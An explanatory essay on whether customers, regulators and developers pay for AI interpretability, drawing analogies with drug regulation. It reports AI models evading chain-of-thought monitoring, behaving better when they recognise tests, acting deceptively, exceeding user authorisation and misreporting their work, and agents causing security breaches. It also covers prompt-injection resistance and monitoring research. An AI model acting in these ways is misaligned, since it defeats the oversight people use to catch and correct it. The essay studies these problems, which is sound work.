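Drug buyers never get to choose between the same drug with and without an explanation, but survey researchers can offer people that choice for AI. They ask people to choose between hypothetical systems that differ in accuracy and in how well anyone can explain them.

### What people say they want

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants, none of them AI experts. Participants liked interpretable AI in many applications, at both higher and lower levels of accuracy and autonomy. They thought interpretability mattered more when the stakes were high or the system was distributing something scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first, even in the cases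 where they had said interpretability mattered most.

The choice also seems to depend on what the AI is for. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days. They compared three AI systems, with different levels of accuracy and explainability, in two medical scenarios and two others. The jurors favoured accuracy in medicine, where someone having a stroke, for example, mostly needs the right diagnosis. In the other scenarios they valued explainability at least as much, partly because an explanation can help people, such as someone turned down for a job, learn and improve their prospects.

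Thirty-six people are too few to estimate public opinion reliably, but after five days of discussion their views should be better informed than most survey answers. If they are typical, medicine is one of the fields where people care least about explanations, and demand for explanations elsewhere would be higher than the drug market suggests.

People tend to approve of every virtue of an AI system when researchers ask about each one separately. *AI-Ethics by Design (2021)* therefore used a conjoint survey, in which respondents choose between packages that each lack something. The packages were versions of tax-fraud detection software that did or didn't comply with each of seven ethical principles, including transparency. On average, the roughly 1,100 German respondents gave the principles about equal weight.

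That survey didn't measure how much people would pay for transparency. Pascal König, Stefan Wurster and Markus Siewert did in a 2022 study in *Big Data & Society*, which had more than 1,000 Germans choose between AI assistants that differed in price and other features. Respondents valued an assistant that could explain itself, but a small increase in price cancelled out the appeal. The study comes close to testing understanding as a feature directly, and it suggests that people would pay for it, though not much. However, respondents weren't spending real money, and a personal assistant is a low-stakes product.

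Two surveys from 2026 give reasons to be careful with answers like these, although neither is about paying for interpretability. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, respondents made about 128,000 choices between pairs of proposals for regulating AI, and they picked the first proposal 55.8% of the time. The researchers balanced the order, so the preference for the first proposal doesn't bias their results, but it suggests some people weren't thinking very hard.

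*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards (2026)* compared what people said they wanted from AI models with how they then rated the models' answers. People's general priorities matched their ratings on similarly general qualities, but had almost no relationship, on average, with the concrete text features that the researchers had designed to represent those qualities. Specific requests were more informative. For example, people's requests about length helped predict how much length affected their ratings. So knowing that someone says they value transparency may not help much in predicting which product they would pick.

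All of these studies concern explanations that an ordinary user could follow. Interpretability research mostly produces findings for engineers, and a customer might never see them.

### What companies ask for when they buy

Businesses show a similar gap between concern and action. In a 2024 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents named explainability as a key risk of generative AI, but only 17% said they were working to reduce it. Those who named the risk but weren't working on it may have been sincerely concerned but found nothing to buy that worked.

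Venture capital firms have asked buyers more directly how they choose. Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 business technology decision-makers in 2024 and found that the most common reasons for switching models were security and safety (46%), price (44%) and performance (42%). In the same year, Andreessen Horowitz reported that companies chose open models, which they can run and inspect themselves, largely for control, meaning that they wanted to keep their data secure and understand why a model produces certain outputs. So some buyers did cite understanding, but alongside data security, which is probably more urgent for most of them. Both firms invest in AI companies, and their findings are two years old in a market that changes quickly.

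Purchasing rules are better evidence, because a supplier has to satisfy them to get paid. In December 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies what to obtain when they buy a large language model (the kind of AI model behind chatbots). The list includes the supplier's acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document describing the model and its tests, user guidance and a way for users to report problems. The executive order behind these rules directs agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring suppliers to hand over a model's weights, the numbers that make up the network.

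The EU's voluntary model clauses for public bodies that buy AI go further. Under them, a supplier should help the buyer explain individual decisions, including the main factors behind a result. A city council that uses these clauses is paying for explanations, mainly so that it can answer to the people affected. Like the juries, it wants reasons for a decision, and a supplier could provide them without knowing much about what happens inside the network.

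### Rising revenue and a model that is harder to monitor

Customers have meanwhile bought a lot of AI. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Press reports put it above $40 billion by August 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

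On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Models like these write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and OpenAI checks it for signs of misbehaviour. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information there, and it sometimes avoided detection when testers told it to. OpenAI described the change as a "substantial decrease" in the model card, which is quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

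A model's chain of thought is the nearest thing to an explanation that developers routinely use, but it had become less reliable. Reading it isn't interpretability in the strict sense, because the model writes the text, which may not match what the network computes. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's "looped Transformer" design alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

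There are several problems with concluding from these facts that customers don't care whether anyone can follow a model's reasoning.

The revenue figures date from before Astra's release, so they can't show how customers reacted to it. Even later figures would be hard to interpret, because Astra differed from Sol in many ways. When OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra was also harder to trick into breaking its rules. A customer who worried a lot about misbehaviour might therefore reasonably have preferred Astra, even though it was harder to monitor.

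OpenAI also does most of the monitoring, rather than its customers. It says it extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of Astra in which the model operates tools, at "significant compute cost". Customers presumably pay some of that cost through the price. A model that is easy to monitor also benefits people who aren't customers, such as the owners of computers that an AI agent might break into. We don't expect buyers to pay for that benefit, just as a drug company won't pay for research that mainly helps its rivals.

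The sales show that many customers will buy a very capable model even if its developer can't fully explain it, and they may well keep buying as it gets harder to monitor. Nobody has offered them a choice between equally capable models where one is easier to monitor, so we don't know whether they would pay more for it. The same is true of modafinil.

### What interpretability companies sell

A few companies sell interpretability, and the best funded is Goodfire, which three founders started in San Francisco in 2024. It raised $7 million that August, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research site. It raised $50 million more in April 2025, and Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* lists Menlo Ventures as the lead investor and Anthropic as a participant. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

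That makes about $207 million, which is a lot for a field that recently existed only in research labs, but roughly what OpenAI took in every two days at its August 2026 rate.

Goodfire describes two uses for its platform in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the announcement of its 2026 funding round. The first is improving models. Goodfire says it halved a language model's hallucinations, or made-up false statements, by using interpretability to guide training. The second is scientific discovery. Some AI models predict things in biology better than human experts can, and Goodfire tries to find out what they have learned. It reports finding a new class of biological markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by examining a model built by the company Prima Mente.

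In both cases, understanding is an input. The first customer wants a model that makes fewer mistakes, and would presumably be just as happy with another method that worked as well. The second case is more unusual because the knowledge is itself the product, but a research institute buys it to make tests or drugs. Goodfire also works with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, on models that read DNA. It suggests that understanding how medical models produce their outputs may help to validate them, which would be like using a drug's mechanism as confirmatory evidence. The investors Glein, Tu and Sirenko, of the venture firm DFJ Growth, make much the same pitch. They call Goodfire's product a "control layer" and mention more efficient tuning of models in financial services.

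Goodfire's announcement names partners including Microsoft but gives no revenue. Its early price list allows a rough estimate of the scale. Contrary Research reports that in 2025 Goodfire charged between $0.35 and $1.90 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), depending on the model's size. It limited each organization to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that used the most expensive model at that limit, day and night, would have processed 72 million tokens a day and paid about $137, or roughly $50,000 a year. A thousand such customers would have brought in $50 million a year. The price also covered the cost of running the model, so only part of it was for interpretability.

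Large customers may have negotiated different terms, and Goodfire now emphasizes close work with a few partners, which could bring in much more money. Still, investors can't have based a $1.25 billion valuation on sales like these, and were betting on what customers might buy later.

Contrary Research also cites an estimate that the market for "explainable AI" would grow from about $10 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2030. This is a poor guide to demand for interpretability, because such forecasts usually cover many kinds of software for explaining and documenting predictions, much of it older than today's language models. Among Goodfire's more direct competitors, Tilde had raised only $8 million and Wisent no more than £500,000.

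Anthropic's investment looks like better evidence of demand, since Anthropic builds models and could use the results. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this kind of interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. But Anthropic invested only $1 million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*). Anthropic also has its own large interpretability team. A developer's spending on its own researchers is probably the best measure of how much it values the work, but these companies don't publish that figure.

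OpenAI explored buying the startup Goodfire, but the deal didn't happen. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents had just caused security breaches inside and outside the company, including one at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand why. IT之家 adds that a senior OpenAI manager suggested paying more than $5 billion, four times Goodfire's valuation in February.

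If the report is right, a developer with an urgent problem was willing to consider paying a great deal for understanding. The figure is uncertain because it comes from unnamed sources and the two sides never agreed on a deal. OpenAI would also have gained a team of scarce researchers and kept them from its rivals, so it would not have been paying for understanding alone. AbbVie's purchase of Cerevel was hard to interpret for a similar reason.

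Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company would be worth more if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. The bankruptcies of deCODE and 23andMe are a reason to doubt this. But Goodfire has one advantage over them, because much of its work concerns a particular customer's model and a rival can't get the same benefit by reading a paper. Its general methods are easier to copy, since the field publishes a lot of its research.

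### What the rules require

Regulators could create demand for interpretability regardless of what customers want, as they did for the hERG test. So far they mostly require AI companies to document their systems, test them and report problems.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. For "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the developer must prepare technical documentation that covers the system's general logic, its main design choices and how it was tested. The developer must also give users enough information to interpret the output and use it properly. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in them. Most of these duties won't apply until December 2027 or later.

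The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models like GPT-6 Astra. Their developers must document details such as the architecture, number of parameters and training method. Developers of the most capable models must also test them adversarially, which means trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce serious risks.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

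| Rule | What the company has to provide | Nearest it comes to the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Documentation, test results, instructions, human oversight | The system's general logic |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Documentation, adversarial tests, risk assessment, incident reports | Architecture, size and training method |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, summary of risk assessments, incident reports | Nothing specific |
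| FDA review of AI medical devices | Evidence of performance, details of the model and its data | The type of model and its inputs |
| US lending law | The main reasons for refusing credit | The factors behind one decision |

None of these rules requires an account of how the network arrives at its outputs. An engineer can state a model's architecture and exact number of parameters without knowing why it gave a particular answer. These details are more like a drug's chemical structure than its mechanism of action. The rules also don't require developers to admit what they can't explain, whereas the FDA's labelling rules do require this for drugs.

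The FDA treats AI devices much as Califf's aspirin remark suggests. It has authorized more than 1,000 of them, mostly by asking whether a device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asked companies to describe the model and the data behind it, show how well it performs in different groups of patients, and say how they would monitor its performance after the sale.

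An older US law gives developers a stronger reason to explain their software. Since 2016, some programs that advise doctors have been exempt from regulation as medical devices. One condition is that the doctor must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images can't use this exemption. A developer that meets the conditions avoids the cost and delay of FDA review, so an explanation can be financially valuable even if no hospital would pay extra for it. The doctor needs the inputs, the logic in plain language and the supporting evidence. These are much harder to provide for a large neural network than for a program that applies published guidelines, and a map of the network's internal features probably wouldn't help a busy doctor.

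US lending law is similar. A lender that refuses someone credit has to give the main reasons, and a low score from a model isn't enough. Lenders therefore have to use models simple enough to yield reasons, or buy tools that extract reasons from complicated ones. Those extracted reasons have the same weakness as the explanations from medical software.

### What developers relied on when they released models

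In 2026 developers still relied mainly on behavioural evaluation to decide whether a model was ready. One might expect them to rely more on understanding, because they make that decision before customers or most regulators see the model, which puts them in the position of a drug company before Phase III.

OpenAI's summary of the safety evidence for Astra consists of behavioral tests. Besides the simulated coding tasks, the company tried to break the model's safeguards, checked how it handled dangerous requests and watched how it behaved in realistic browsing and office settings. The summary includes no interpretability results. But OpenAI says in it that Astra's reduced monitorability shows the importance of developing ways to audit models "beyond examining the model's chain of thought", and interpretability is an obvious candidate.

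Behavioural tests were also enough to stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorized or for telling them what work it had done. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. OpenAI didn't need to know why the model behaved this way to decide against selling it, just as Merck didn't need a full explanation of rofecoxib's heart risk to withdraw the drug. Knowing the cause would probably help a lot in repairing the model, though.

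Anthropic uses interpretability more openly, though its headline evidence is also behavioural. In its June 2026 account of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic summarized the model's alignment with measures such as how well it resisted misuse, how often it took risky actions unprompted and how much it flattered users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, bases its summary partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic found no new concerning properties in Opus 5. This resembles the FDA's willingness to count trials of similar drugs, but the two models are alike in capabilities and behaviour, and nobody has shown that they work the same way inside.

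Interpretability work on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, produced an unwelcome result. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing that it was being tested, it behaved more deceptively. According to All Things How, the increase was larger than in earlier models, and Anthropic said that the finding needed more work and that it hadn't fully resolved the matter before release. So Anthropic paid for this research and published the result, but didn't delay the release because of it. That may have been sensible, since it is hard to know how far a result from an artificially altered model applies to the ordinary one, much as it is hard for a drug company to know whether a worrying result in mice applies to people.

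ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let researchers from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models from inside the company. One reason was that OpenAI had agreed to independent assessments under an accord with the White House. Another was a lawsuit that California filed in the same week, claiming that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The threat of lawsuits was also one reason drug companies adopted safety tests quickly.

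Most of the planned work is behavioural. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will spend four months on questions such as whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, and whether models have tried to do so inside OpenAI. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Thezvi and other critics say the access falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety group, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships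 over time.

Goodfire's job is the one that is clearly interpretability work. Its researchers will examine the internals of models during training for known risks and unexpected behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss. It isn't clear how much OpenAI is paying, if anything. Goodfire is an odd choice of independent assessor, since OpenAI recently considered buying it and Goodfire hopes to sell its tools to developers. But the arrangement makes more sense as debugging than as an audit. ITPro reports that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

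## Where the comparison between drugs and AI holds and where it fails

A developer that releases a model because it did well in behavioural tests is doing roughly what the FDA does when it approves a drug because it did well in trials. Whether test results are enough for AI depends on how similar the two cases are. Most of the published argument is about medical software. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

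### London's case for tested results

Alex John London argues that we expect engineers to explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly everything that matters about its loads and materials. Doctors rarely know that much about a disease or a treatment, and patients have suffered when doctors put theory ahead of evidence. For decades surgeons removed as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. The heart drugs in CAST would be another example. London concludes that where causal knowledge is this poor, a carefully tested result is worth more than an explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice".

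Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that accuracy doesn't guarantee benefit to patients, because a doctor has to act on the output and may ignore a good system or follow a bad one. They add that if doctors prefer software they can understand, designers have a reason to build it, even if the preference is a prejudice, because software can't help patients if doctors don't use it. Understanding would then be a feature that customers want. They cite a study in which some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas and didn't much mind how accurate it was. This is some evidence of such a preference, but we can infer little from it about what a hospital would pay.

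Cinà and colleagues think the comparison with drugs is "misguided", because medicine already demands more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only trained specialists can operate an X-ray machine, because someone has to control the ways it can fail. They also accuse London's side of offering a false choice between testing a model thoroughly and explaining it, since a developer can do both. An explanation might even inform the testing, by showing that a model relies on something clinically absurd before anyone pays for a trial.

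The strongest objection to London's argument is that AI test results hold up poorly in new settings. A drug usually has at least roughly the same effect on patients outside the trial, while a model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that beat specialists during its development but couldn't grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand, where the lighting was poor. They answer that such failures come from the training data and the testing, which a developer can disclose without explaining any single output. They are probably right about the Thai hospital, because an explanation that highlighted part of a retinal photograph would not have warned anyone about the lighting.

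London answers that hospitals should use AI only for the specific tasks it has been tested on, much as a drug has approved uses, and should keep checking it. Software that grades photographs of retinas has one task, but people use a model like GPT-6 Astra for tasks that nobody listed in advance, so nobody can do the testing his argument requires. He therefore makes a good case for buying opaque software with a narrow job, but a much weaker one for buying an opaque general-purpose model.

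Accuracy may also be the wrong standard for some narrow jobs. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that when a hospital uses AI to allocate scarce treatment, fairness requires an explanation. The citizens' juries made a similar distinction between diagnosing someone correctly and telling someone why a decision went against them.

### Ghassemi's case against explanations

Marzyeh Ghassemi and her colleagues also recommend validation, but mainly because they think current methods of explaining individual decisions are bad. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of her talk, people in one experiment were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula. In her own research, experts rated advice as less reliable if they thought it came from an AI, but were as likely as novices to base their decisions on it.

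Boris Babic and colleagues made a similar argument in *Science* in 2021. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they call what users get from such explanations "ersatz understanding". The methods still have serious problems, including instability and limited fidelity to what the model computes, according to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026). A wrong explanation can be worse than none, as with the misidentified cancer-drug targets.

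Hatherley has since defended these explanations with Aastrup Munch and Christian Bjerring. Their paper, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026), accepts that the explanations only approximate what a model does, but argues that they can still make doctors and software more accurate together. Cinà and colleagues add that the criticism applies mostly to images, where a highlighted region might matter to the model for many different reasons. In a health record, each entry has a clear meaning. If the software rates a patient as high-risk mainly because of a glucose reading that the doctor knows is a laboratory error, the doctor can discount the rating.

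Giving doctors explanations of an AI's output is probably useful in some settings and harmful in others, so a hospital would be sensible to ask for evidence that the explanations help before paying extra for them. None of this counts against interpretability research for engineers, and Ghassemi herself recommends using explanations for audits.

### Zittrain's debt and the problem of interactions

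Jonathan Zittrain accepts that it is often right to use an answer nobody can explain, and says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because no one knows how it works. He uses "intellectual debt" to mean the harm that comes later, when the answer fails in a way no one could foresee. He thinks this debt grows faster when several opaque systems interact.

A thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs, and nobody could run a trial of each pair. Doctors often learn of a bad combination only when patients fall ill, as happened with terfenadine and erythromycin. But once researchers know that the enzyme CYP3A4 clears terfenadine from the body, they can test each drug separately to see whether it blocks the enzyme or depends on it. That takes 2,000 laboratory tests instead of half a million trials. Covering other enzymes and other kinds of interaction takes more tests, but still far fewer than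 one for every pair. This is one of the best arguments for paying to understand mechanisms, and Zittrain could have developed it further.

His example of interacting software supports his argument less well. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a used book about flies listed on Amazon for more than $1.7 million. One seller's software set its price at 99.83% of a rival's, and the rival's software set its price at 127.059% of the first seller's, so each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. At one round a day, a $50 book would pass $1.7 million in about six weeks.

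Each rule in this story was a single multiplication that its seller could have explained. The trouble came from how the rules combined, and someone watching the price could have prevented it. Likewise, a complete explanation of every AI model might help predict what thousands of them will do together, but it would not be enough. Nobody has yet found a counterpart to CYP3A4 in AI models, a part so widely shared that one test of it would predict most bad combinations.

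London's side could also reply that a false theory doesn't clear the intellectual debt. Pfizer had a theory about torcetrapib, and patients died anyway. Zittrain proposes a public "balance sheet" of unexplained answers, with academics free to examine the systems behind them, which fits his view that society takes on this debt. If he is right, much of the later harm falls on people other than the customer, and AI sales will understate the value of understanding, as they do the value of easy monitoring.

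### How models differ from molecules

Aspirin is the same molecule that Bayer introduced in 1899, so the 1971 explanation of how it works was still useful to doctors. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a full account of how GPT-5.6 Sol worked would have lost much of its commercial value when Astra came out. A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI launched.

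This reduces demand for detailed study of any particular model. But test results go out of date just as quickly, so knowledge that carried over from one model to the next would be more valuable than it is in medicine. Some of it seems to carry over. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked in several models for a pattern of activity that separates test questions from ordinary conversation. In the Olmo models, whose makers publish versions from different stages of training, the pattern was almost identical across the last three stages, with a similarity of at least 0.998 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. It was less similar to the pattern in the original, partly trained versions (0.72 and 0.83). This is evidence about later training of the same model, and the pattern could change more in a new design, such as Astra's looped one.

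A company can't sell a drug until regulators approve it, and knowing how the drug works can make approval cheaper, so the law creates demand for understanding. Most AI needs no approval, so its developers have no such cost to reduce, which lowers demand for understanding, probably by a lot. Customers do have more reason to ask for evidence when no regulator has checked the product, but most of them would find it cheaper to run their own tests than to study a model's internals. A law that required approval for AI would raise demand for understanding only if regulators let interpretability results count towards approval.

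In contrast, the low cost of studying a model should increase demand. An engineer can record every number in the network, run an identical copy a thousand times, change one thing and see what happens. Heidari and colleagues found their pattern with just 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an evaluator. Nobody can run experiments like these on a patient, and experiments on mice are slower and may not apply to people.

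Low cost makes understanding more attractive as an input, but it gives customers no reason to pay extra for it. Customers who use a closed model over the internet also usually can't examine it, though its developer can. Even with access, reading all of a model's numbers is far from enough to know what they mean, as is also true of reading a genome.

### What a clean test record can rule out

A drug trial tests a drug on roughly the kind of people who will take it. The match is never perfect, and Cinà and colleagues note that many trials enrol unrepresentative patients, but the drug's purpose is known. A general-purpose model has no single purpose that limits its possible uses. This makes understanding more valuable, because knowing how a model works might help predict what it will do in situations that nobody has tested.

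Simple statistics show how common a harm could be even if testing finds no cases of it. If each patient independently has probability *p* of suffering a harm, the chance that none of *n* patients suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rare harm, this chance falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. So if none of the *n* patients suffers the harm, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

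Suppose none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers a certain harm. The trial rules out, at 95% confidence, a rate above 1 in 1,000, but if a million people then take the drug, it could still harm up to 1,000 of them. If a developer runs a million tests of its model without a failure, the upper limit is much lower, at 3 in a million, but that still allows up to 3,000 failures in a billion uses. OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure. Many of the failures would be trivial, so the concern is about models that can do serious damage in a single failure.

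The calculation is valid only if the tests resemble real use, and often they don't, for good reasons. OpenAI builds some of its tests from difficult cases in real conversations because these expose more failures, and it warns that the resulting error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Six days after releasing Astra, it expanded the system card to explain that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

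People also deliberately look for a model's failures, which they don't do with a drug's side effects. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in which hidden instructions, for example in a document, try to take control of the model, up from 96.23% earlier. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would now need about 330 tries for an even chance of success, compared with 18 before, but a computer can make 330 tries quickly.

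### A drug cannot recognize a trial

Researchers use placebos and blinding because patients and doctors can recognize a trial, but a drug like modafinil binds to the dopamine transporter in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring the result. A language model, however, responds to text, and the text of a test often differs from the text of real work. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real work "evaluation awareness."

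Other products have behaved differently in tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and limit their pollution properly only during those tests. Regulators learned of this after university researchers measured the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. Heidari and colleagues found this distinction even in the partly trained Olmo models.

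In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported on an attempt to train models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions across a set of tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, and less common when they added them. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing the tests.

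Later models seem to recognize tests more often and say so less often. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by the think tank IAPS, cites the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified a test 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

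*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether recognizing a test changes what a model does. One team altered models' internal signs of test awareness and found that this changed their safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied by model. Another team, led by Knecht, added or removed statements about being in a test from the reasoning of openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers. This result is only partly reassuring, because Knecht's team changed only what the models wrote, and a model may respond to a test without writing anything about it.

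Suppose, as a worst case, that a model never fails when it recognizes a test. Then:

measured failure rate = share of tests the model doesn't recognize × failure rate in real use

If the model recognizes 80% of its tests, its real failure rate is five times the measured one. The same assumption weakens the rule of three, because only the unrecognized tests count. For a million tests without a failure, again with illustrative numbers:

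| Share of tests the model recognizes | Tests that count | Failures still possible in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% | 200,000 | 15,000 |
| 98% | 20,000 | 150,000 |
| All | 0 | No limit |

The true effect is presumably smaller, and for some models it may be close to zero. But a developer with only test results can't tell which row it is in, and running more tests of the same kind won't help much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) slightly overstates the problem when it calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", because a developer can make its tests more realistic or monitor real use, which is how Volkswagen got caught. However, monitoring reveals a problem only after it has reached customers.

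This is probably the difference that most increases a developer's demand for understanding. People in medicine trust trials partly because a drug can't behave better just because it is being tested.

### Whether interpretability can supply the missing knowledge

Interpretability may not be able to meet this demand. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the optimistic case in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hopes for something like a brain scan for AI models, which would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power even if the model's behaviour gave no sign of it. Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. As evidence of progress, he described an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with interpretability tools.

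Amodei also expected interpretability to give Anthropic a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. He was predicting that customers would want understanding as a product feature. He has an obvious interest in that prediction, but he was also putting his company's money into the research.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied the following month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compare AI models to complex systems such as the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from enormous numbers of small interactions. Such a system may have no explanation that is both accurate and short enough for a person to understand. They also point out that interpretability researchers had spent years on one promising method after another, and that Google DeepMind had just cut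 back its work on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into recognizable concepts, after disappointing results.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support some study of a model's internals. They would rather start from large patterns of activity associated with a concept such as honesty, and examine finer detail only as far as is useful. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he isn't a neutral judge either.

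Neel Nanda led the Google DeepMind team that cut back on sparse autoencoders. In a May 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argued that no current approach, internal or behavioural, was likely to show with high confidence that a very capable model was safe. He still valued interpretability as one safeguard among several, because it can fail in different ways from behavioural tests. That December his team announced that it would stop trying to fully reverse-engineer models and would instead work on practical problems where it could measure progress, using the simplest method that worked.

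Results from 2026 mostly support Nanda. Anthropic suppressed some of Claude Opus 4.6's internal signs of being in a test, before running a similar experiment on Opus 4.7. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage reporting that misaligned behaviour increased moderately, to a rate above that of the unaltered Claude Opus 4.5 but below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random changes to the model had substantially smaller effects, so the increase probably didn't come just from damaging it. No ordinary behavioural test could have estimated how far the model's good results depended on recognizing the test. The method is close to the one Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, and it didn't require a full explanation of the model.

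Tools for reading a model's internal activity still miss a lot. A set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also titled *Evaluation Awareness*, breaks down the model's turns in conversation during tests. In 6.5% of turns, the model's internal activity suggested it was aware of being tested, but its output didn't mention it. In 0.8% only the output showed awareness, and in 0.3% both did. Reading the output alone would therefore have missed most of the cases. But the internal method clearly picked up only about a quarter of the 1.1% of turns where the model did mention a test, which is too few to rely on it.

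Heidari and colleagues had similar trouble with six openly available models. Each model had an internal pattern that, at the best layer, separated test questions from ordinary conversation with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But benchmark questions differ from everyday chat in style and subject, so the pattern may partly reflect those differences. It also hardly predicted which questions would lead a model to write that it was being tested, and for most of the models a random direction predicted this about as well. Yet pushing a model's activity towards the test end of the pattern made such statements more common, so the pattern has some connection with what the model writes.

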